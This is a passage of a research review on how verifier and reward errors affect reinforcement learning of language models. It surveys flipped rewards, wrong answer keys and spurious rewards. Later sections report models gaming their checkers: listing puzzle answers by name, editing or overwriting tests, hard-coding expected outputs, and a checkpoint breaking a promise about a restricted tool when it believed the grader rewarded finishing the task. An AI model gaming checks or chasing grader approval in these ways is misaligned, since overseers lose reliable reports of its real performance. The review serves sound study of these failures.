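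Swapping n and f leaves the chances of keeping, reversing and erasing the advantages unchanged. The researchers tried 25 combinations of rates, but this design cannot show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice to put precision first, but according to its revised version, the experiments establish no general preference between precision and recall.

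#### Results with confidence intervals

The most thorough test used whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per rate. The untrained model scored 0.487. The table averages scores from two fixed checkpoints late in training, rather than using each run's best score, which may be high by chance.

| Flip rate | J | Late score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% confidence interval |
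|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

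The loss is clear at a flip rate of 40%. At rates up to 20%, the observed losses are below one point, but the intervals also allow losses of around three or four points. The intervals describe only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so a new set of problems would add uncertainty. The revised paper therefore does not claim a flip rate below which noise is safe.

At a 50% corruption rate, final scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The runs' best checkpoints still averaged 0.599, above the starting score. The penalty for missing code was left uncorrupted, which probably helped because it kept training the policy to finish its answers in the right format.

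Noise may also make a policy less reliable without reducing the share of problems it can solve in several attempts. At a flip rate of 40%, the policy's best single-attempt solve rate was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training. The best share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% for both.

A small check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave peak scores of 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% flips and 0.603 with 30%. The untrained model scored 0.540. Each setting had one run, and the clean gain was only six points, so the check could hardly have detected a modest loss.

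### Flipping all the verdicts on a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported similar tolerance in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They flipped the rewards for all four answers to a question together. They trained Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty, using PPO, which takes its baseline from a second network that predicts rewards rather than from the group of answers.

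On MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. The peak was 72.02% when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, and training failed only when that share was 50%.

Lv and colleagues infer that wrong answers must contain useful reasoning, since rewarding so many of them did little harm. A simpler explanation, from the theory of random errors, is that the average update still favours correct answers at a flip rate of 40%, because J is still 0.2.

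Another of their experiments suggests that the run with 40% of verdicts flipped was less successful than it looks. They rewarded the policy for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, before the responses grew so long that the length limit cut them off. Most of the rise from 5% therefore needed no information about correctness. Clean verdicts beat the phrase reward by 5.6 points, and verdicts with 40% flips beat it by 1.8. By that measure, the flips removed about two-thirds of what the verdicts contributed.

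#### The Llama collapse

Noise tolerance also depended on the policy. Qwen2.5-3B tolerated noise about as well as the 7B model, but Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning, because the Llama model also did poorly with clean rewards. The theory describes the average update, and random variation around that average may affect a weak policy more. When correct answers are rare, flipping the rewards for a question usually rewards four wrong answers. GRPO would give all four an advantage of 0 because their rewards are equal. PPO's baseline cannot predict the flip, so PPO would make all four more likely. This could destabilise training, although the experiment did not test it.

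*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes the difference between the two model families to what they learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. Training a Llama model on more mathematical text beforehand made it respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen.

The task or the algorithm probably matters too. In the MBPP experiments, the same Llama-3.1-8B model reached peak scores between 0.643 and 0.678 with whole-group flips, and 0.658 with clean rewards. Each noisy setting had only one run, and scores later fell well below these peaks even without noise.

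### More rollouts for each prompt

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more compute makes up for random reward errors, as it should if the errors only slow learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, injecting false positives and false negatives at chosen rates and varying the number of rollouts per prompt. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted as the number of rollouts grew, and each increase brought a smaller benefit.

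The result is evidence against using larger groups as a substitute for a better verifier. It is weaker evidence against the "rate, not fate" theory, in which the noisy run catches up by taking more steps. Extra rollouts make each update less random, but they do not change J or the number of updates.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. Rad and colleagues found the opposite in code generation. Both results are compatible with the learning equation, which implies that, at equal error rates, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do when the policy succeeds on less than half of its attempts, and less when it succeeds on more than half.

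The success rate of Rad and colleagues' policy stayed far below half, while Agrawal and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 71% on GSM8K. This difference could explain the different results, though small groups and other training details may also contribute.

### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key affects every attempt at that problem, because the checker compares each one with the same wrong reference. Mistakes in the flip experiments so far do not persist in this way.

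Suppose the answer key lists 43 for 17 + 25. The policy answers 42 half the time, 43 a fifth of the time and something else otherwise. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.4 on this question, and it will be negative every time the question comes up. If 90% of the other keys are right, the average J across the dataset is still high, even though training pushes the policy the wrong way on the questions with wrong keys.

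#### The model's own mistakes as labels

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) starts from a set of supposedly wrong labels that Rulin Shao and colleagues built for *Spurious Rewards* (2025). The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the reference answers. Training the same model on them brought its accuracy within 5% of what it reached with correct labels.

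Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker had failed to match equal expressions. To clean the set, they used GPT-5 Pro to find every valid answer to each problem, then compared the labels with those answers using Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. A check of 100 of the judge's decisions found no mistakes.

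They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO. Compared with training on correct labels, training on only wrong labels lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC. The average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. Rewarding any answer in the required format, right or wrong, worked at least as well as training on the wrong labels.

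The wrong labels were easy for the policy to match because they were mistakes it already tended to make. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. When both had several attempts, its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's. The MBPP policy trained with 40% flips had kept its success rate over 16 attempts, so consistent errors may narrow the range of problems a policy can solve in a way that random errors do not.

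Changing the algorithm did not help much when half the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang tried Dr. GRPO and other variants, including some that alter the clipping or discard groups of responses that all received the same reward. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels.

#### Human errors in a database task

Labels made from a model's own mistakes are an artificial test, so Zhu and Kang also used BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The answer key for each question is a query written by a person, and the model earns a reward if its query returns the same result. The researchers checked 600 training examples and had to correct 372 (62%).

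They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples. This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary annotation errors matter, because the questions stayed the same and the errors were real. However, they did not set the error rate, so the experiment shows the benefit of one correction effort but not how accuracy falls as errors increase.

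#### Labels the policy can and cannot produce

A wrong label can mislead the policy only if the policy sometimes gives that same wrong answer. If the label for 17 + 25 is "banana", which the policy never answers, all the rollouts earn 0 and the question has no effect on the update. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a label inactive. If the label is 43 and the policy sometimes answers 43, the label is active, and training strengthens the mistake.

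The experiment compared inactive and active noise by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems. Inactive noise replaced labels with text the model was very unlikely to write. Active noise replaced them with wrong answers the model had just produced, so the labels changed as its mistakes changed. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

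| Wrong labels | Math, inactive | Math, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Before training, the model scored 24.8% on the math benchmarks and 27.7% on the others. With 90% inactive labels, it still improved considerably, even though only 80 problems had a usable answer key, but with 90% active labels it ended up scoring lower than before training. At noise rates between 30% and 70%, scores under the two kinds of noise differed by less than two points on the math benchmarks and by five to eight points on the others, so testing only on math would have missed much of the damage.

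Early in training, accuracy rose almost as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the correctly labelled ones, but it fell behind later. Yang and colleagues explain this by transfer, meaning that learning to solve one problem helps with similar ones. This help can outweigh a problem's wrong label as long as not too many labels are wrong. Their theorem gives a limit on the share of wrong labels. The limit rises with the strength of transfer and falls with the size of the updates from wrong labels.

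They used this early improvement to repair the labels. Their method replaces a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer has been becoming more frequent and was also the most common over earlier rounds. With half the labels wrong, the repair raised math accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% for active noise and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive noise. With 90% active noise, accuracy reached only 25.1%, presumably because the policy's most common answers were no longer reliable.

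Zhu and Kang also trained with random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as labels, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This does not fit the distinction easily, because few of these labels would match anything the policy wrote, so most should have been inactive and left it unchanged. Chance matches may have caused the drop. With no correct labels, they are almost the only source of reward, and GRPO gives a single match in a group of 16 an advantage of +3.87.

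### Random rewards that raised scores

*Spurious Rewards* reported that rewards decided by a coin flip helped, even though such rewards have a J of 0 and should give the policy no tendency to improve. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam published after the model's release.

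#### Clipping

Rulin Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. With a limit of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. They argued that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes writing its reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

Clipping makes the average effect of a random reward differ from zero. Suppose a token's probability has grown by a factor of 1.5 since the model generated the text, and its advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The clipped objective is 1.2 when the advantage is +1 and −1.5 when it is −1, so the average is −0.15. If the factor is between 0.8 and 1.2, the average is 0. Training therefore pulls the factor back towards this range, whether or not the answer is right.

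*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the size of the clipping effect and concludes that this effect provides no meaningful learning signal. It finds that clipping makes the policy's outputs more predictable. This can help or hurt, depending on what the policy already tends to do.

#### Test contamination

If the test problems were in Qwen's training data, random rewards might only be helping it recall their answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this explanation with random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the evidence, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also report that only correct rewards brought stable gains on a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen.

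*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in Qwen2.5 that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers after training on spurious rewards. The paper treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which is a weakness because some of those answers could reflect better reasoning.

Contamination explains why the gains were concentrated in one model family and on older tests, but it does not explain gains in models that have not memorised the test.

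#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues report such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, and argue that a strong enough model can benefit from random rewards without contamination. Their experiments also relied mainly on MATH-500, so the Llama results are more persuasive. But those results conflict with the earlier finding that Llama models gained little. Chen and colleagues also discuss objections from Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

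Chance may explain some of this inconsistency. When J is 0, separate runs can produce very different results, as the MBPP runs with 50% flips did, so a gain in a few runs is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

### Disagreements that depend on the type of corruption

Gupta and Joshi point out that the claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough and the claim that noisy data is destructive refer to different kinds of corruption. If each reward is flipped independently with 40% probability, J is 0.2 on every question, whereas if 40% of the answer keys are wrong, J is 1 on most questions and zero or negative on the rest. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions, which resembles using a wrong key, but their 150 training steps covered at most 19,200 of 57,000 problems, so the policy had little chance to learn any particular mistake by repetition.

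Zhu and Kang object that random flips poorly model deterministic, rule-based checkers, which is a good reason not to treat the flip experiments as estimates of how much error a real checker can have. Wrong answer keys are also an imperfect model, since a checker that rejects an unusual format may still accept the same answer written another way.

The dispute over training entirely on wrong labels arose largely because some of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Training failed at 50% flips, as the theory predicts when J is 0. This makes the gains from random rewards harder to explain, because those verdicts were equally uninformative.

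It is also unclear whether flipping verdicts one at a time does more harm than flipping them together. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips on individual answers to slow training without much effect on the final result. In the MBPP experiments, flipping verdicts on individual programs lowered final scores by two to five points, while flipping whole groups at the same rate had no clear effect. One team used PPO and the other used GRPO, whose group baseline makes it unusually robust to whole-group flips, so a fair comparison would need to test both kinds of flip under both algorithms.

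## Errors the model can learn to trigger

Training cannot make random verifier errors more frequent. An update may reinforce a wrong answer that passed by chance, but the next answer like it is no more likely to pass. However, if the verifier's false positives depend on some feature of the response, responses with that feature receive higher rewards on average, so training makes them more common.

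Suppose the policy answers correctly 20% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct answer and any response that contains a certain phrase. At first the phrase appears in 5% of both correct and incorrect responses, so the false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95. A response with the phrase always earns 1, while one without it earns 0.2 on average, so training makes the phrase more common and the false-positive rate rises. Once every response contains the phrase, J is 0 and all the rewards in a group are equal, so the policy stops learning.

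Systematic false negatives tend to shrink instead, as the policy drops whatever feature the verifier wrongly rejects.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested these predictions on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They chose the difficulty so that a perfect verifier would raise accuracy from about 20% to about 90%, then added one kind of error at a time. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

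| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
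| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper calls the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. This happened when the verifier rejected the formula marker, because the policy stopped using the marker and then learned normally. The paper also counts the random errors as delays, although OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. It is unknown whether OLMo would have caught up with more steps.

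In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. With the 10% tolerance, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. Part of the earlier rise may not reflect better arithmetic, because the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of the problems at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. Accuracy at the plateau also understates what the models can do. Given 16 attempts, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" trigger solved 90.0% of problems at least once, against 91.0% after clean training. The gap was wider for OLMo, at 82.6% against 96.2%.

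The collapse under the "python" trigger happened because the policy learned to write text that looked like code and then make up the result of running it. With "Certainly", it only added a polite opening to mostly sound reasoning.

In one test, a verifier that rejected every answer written in English only delayed learning, even though its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can adapt like this only if the verifier accepts some other way of answering, so it could not adapt on a type of problem where the verifier rejected every answer.

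The pattern held over three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other models did not harm it. Some features were also hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, although it rose higher when the range was close to the length the policy already favoured.

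### Conditional advantage

To explain why one trigger causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give the response. In the earlier group of eight with two correct answers, A* is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The conditional advantage then depends on which responses contain the trigger:

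| Responses containing the trigger | C(t) |
|---|---|
| Both correct ones | +1.73 |
| One correct, one wrong | +0.58 |
| One correct, three wrong | 0 |
| Three wrong | −0.58 |

C(t) indicates whether the behaviour that spreads with the trigger tends to come with right or wrong answers. In a single group, it is zero when responses with the trigger are right exactly as often as the group as a whole. It does not measure how much reward the trigger brings, since the faulty verifier gives every response with the trigger full reward.

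The researchers then chose 51 three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses and trained the model once with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the results.

| Trigger phrase | C(t) | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
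| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare at first. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and died out. The proposed explanation is that correct answers seldom contained it, so rewarding them strengthened other ways of writing.

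Gupta and Joshi summarise this result by saying that the loss follows conditional advantage times initial frequency, but these four runs don't fit a simple product. The products for the two negative phrases are −0.017 and −0.008, closer to each other than to either of the other two products, yet one phrase destroyed the policy and the other barely affected it. Treating frequency and conditional advantage as two separate conditions is safer.

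The theory of random errors also does not predict the collapse. "Reason step by" began with a false-positive rate of only about 13%, so J was about 0.87. Because this verifier accepts every correct answer, J could never fall below 0, and the theory would predict slower learning at worst. Correct answers never receive a negative advantage, but they still become rarer if responses with the trigger gain probability faster. A habit that training strengthens on one problem also spreads to others.

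A trigger must also earn the model more reward than solving the problem does. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger. A trigger that earns 0.5 on average earns less than ordinary solutions once those are correct more than half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure is calculated from perfect verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier accepts the trigger.

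### One-sided tolerance and occasional perfect verdicts

Egashira and colleagues also removed one side of the tolerance for inexact answers, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the right one, or only below it. The one-sided tolerance did more harm than the symmetric one, especially to OLMo, and the false-positive rate again approached 100%.

This is probably because a one-sided rule rewards bias. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy usually lands within 4 of the number it aims for. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 nearly always works. If it accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 fails about half the time and aiming at 105 nearly always works, so training pushes the policy to overestimate. A policy that calculated exactly would earn full reward under either rule, so the harm depends on the policy often being slightly wrong.

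The one-sided rule has the lower false-positive rate at the start of training, and therefore the higher J. A developer who compared the two verifiers on a fixed set of answers would choose it, even though it does more damage in training.

The researchers also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this on every tenth step, performance that would have plateaued mostly still improved, but with a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step.

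The policy usually kept using the trigger despite this treatment. It learned to combine the trigger with correct working, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and the policy learned nothing from the steps that verifier judged. All the useful learning then came from the steps with perfect verdicts, which explains why progress was slow but in the right direction.

### What verdicts alone cannot reveal

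Outside such experiments, developers have no perfect verifier to monitor the false-positive rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what developers can still find out without one. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and it calls an accepted wrong answer a hack. If the verifier accepts a share p of responses, and a share q of those are hacks, then the average reward is p and the true accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 45%, the average reward rises but accuracy falls from 42% to 38.5%.

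Their main result gives the condition under which q grows at a given moment of training:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Each s is the gradient of the log-probability of one kind of response: G for correct answers, H for hacks and N for rejected answers. The first term, which the paper calls leakage, is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. If it is negative, ordinary learning works against the hacks. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks can reinforce themselves once they are common. This would account for the two negative phrases in the arithmetic runs, if leakage was negative for both but "reason step by" was common enough for the second term to outweigh it.

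In simulations with a simple learner that picks from a fixed list of responses, the outcome also depended on the starting point. When hacks began as 10% of accepted responses, accuracy rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

Moya and colleagues then prove that hacks cannot be detected from the training record alone. They compare two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are hacks. The prompts, rollouts, rewards and gradients are identical in both, so a monitor that uses only these cannot tell the cases apart. Knowing that some hacks exist does not help to find them, because swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" also leaves the record unchanged. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record, including a KL penalty, is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct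 answers.

These theorems are about guarantees, and they do not rule out detecting hacks in practice. They show that detection takes information beyond the verifier's verdicts, such as knowledge of the task, which the proofs exclude. A person with that knowledge can see that a response that merely repeats the prompt is not an answer.

#### What audits add

An audit supplies that information by revealing whether one accepted answer is really correct. The obvious correction is to push the policy away from the hacks that the audits find, but this can also make correct answers less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove part of the push:

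correction = −λ · [h − (g · h / |g|²) · g]

Here h is the direction that makes the audited hacks more likely, g is the direction that increases the verifier's acceptance rate, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The subtraction makes the correction perpendicular to g, so to a first approximation acceptance rises as it would without the correction. Any probability the correction takes from hacks therefore goes to correct answers. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards them.

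The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. It then trained for 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each. The table gives averages over five runs.

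| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | none | 30.5% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | none | 2.2% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the full correction | all | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with the full correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with the simpler push | a quarter | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The subtraction did not change the final result, but with full auditing it sped up progress, giving 85.0% correct after five rounds against 65.6% for the simpler push.

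This was a favourable test because every audit was accurate. The model also already knew how to solve the task and how to copy the hint, so the audits only had to make it choose solving more often. Auditing may also have an advantage over the perfect verifier used occasionally in the arithmetic experiment, because it penalises hacks instead of just not rewarding them, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

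### Loopholes that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers chose the trigger. Process reward models and judges have exploitable errors of their own, and so do ordinary programs.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labeled by whether it goes east, and must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels, so a response that lists the eastbound trains by name passes without stating any rule. To catch this, the researchers rename the trains and check the same response again, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

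Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced such lists for 74% of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 produced only four in all. GPT-5 mini produced none with low reasoning effort, 32 with medium effort and more than 80 with high effort. Eight models without RLVR training produced none.

The comparison between models is suggestive at best, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR produced no such lists either. OLMo 3.1, which was trained like the larger of these two but with more RLVR, produced 13.

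Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice, for about 500 steps each time, and changed only the verifier. With the ordinary checker, the reward and the score on renamed trains rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared when the verifier used renamed trains. Fixing the verifier took only a small change once the researchers knew what it failed to check.

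#### Inherited hacking

A model's earlier training can affect whether it finds a loophole. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote its solution in one file and could also edit a second file, which contained the test. It could therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, weakening the test or making the problem easier. A separate check, not used in training, recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

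Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on the task with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and 1.2% of these were cheats. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of their rollouts at the peak. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

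The loophole was equally available in both experiments. The demonstrations probably changed how often the policy tried it at the start, and this starting frequency also mattered in the arithmetic runs. A further test supports this explanation, because with the number of demonstrations fixed at 2,000, three small models began to cheat later when 5% of the demonstrations were cheats than when 10% or 20% were.

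Removing the cheats from the demonstrations kept cheating near zero in Qwen2.5-7B throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Penalising detected cheats during reinforcement learning also reduced cheating and let the model keep improving. Instructions not to tamper with the test reduced cheating too, but with the stricter version the model solved none of the puzzles.

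A model that cheats less early in training may still learn to cheat later. Gupta and Joshi describe a case, reported by Wu and colleagues, in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator. Its first attempts failed and became less common, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, it cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

The habit also carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by hard-coding the expected answers. This share rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial. The models had learned a different trick in training, which suggests that they had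 acquired something broader than a single exploit.

### Does training make models seek the grader's approval?

A model can exploit a verifier out of narrow habit, without any notion of what a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks for a more general tendency. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

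Reading the model's reasoning is not enough to measure this, because a model can act on such a belief without mentioning it. The researchers instead changed the belief. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which implied that graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The companion article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) defines the result as

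grader gap = (use of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (use of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies also controls for the possibility that a model uses a style more just because documents mention it.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning continued, while preferences between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and was then given a task that required it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and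 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. The average grader gap was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Højmark and colleagues report that the gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less thoroughly.

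The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results also do not show that verifier errors caused the change. A model might learn to attend to the grader even if the grader were always right, since doing so would still earn reward.

The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but the effect did not replicate.

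Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so the two results can both be right. The amount of reinforcement learning may matter. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model wrote that it might be in a test. The same longer-trained version also began listing trains by name in the logic puzzles. Neither behaviour is reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, but both suggest that a checkpoint with less RLVR may understate the effects of longer training.

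Researchers could find out whether verifier errors contribute by training the same model with an accurate verifier and with an exploitable one, then comparing the grader gaps, but none of these studies did so.

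## Training against answer checkers and test suites of different accuracy

The checkers that developers use make a mixture of errors that nobody chose. To learn how much these errors matter, researchers train the same model on the same problems in separate runs, each with a different real checker.

### How a rule-based checker reads an answer

A rule-based answer checker first extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the policy is prompted to put it in. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer as text, as a number within some tolerance, or as an algebraic expression.

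Each stage can reject a correct answer. Extraction fails if the policy states its answer in a sentence instead of the box. Normalisation fails if the checker leaves the full stop in "1/2." and then cannot read the fraction. Comparison fails if recognising that two forms are equal takes knowledge that isn't in the rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. In another case the reference was "n choose 4", and the checker rejected the same quantity written out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

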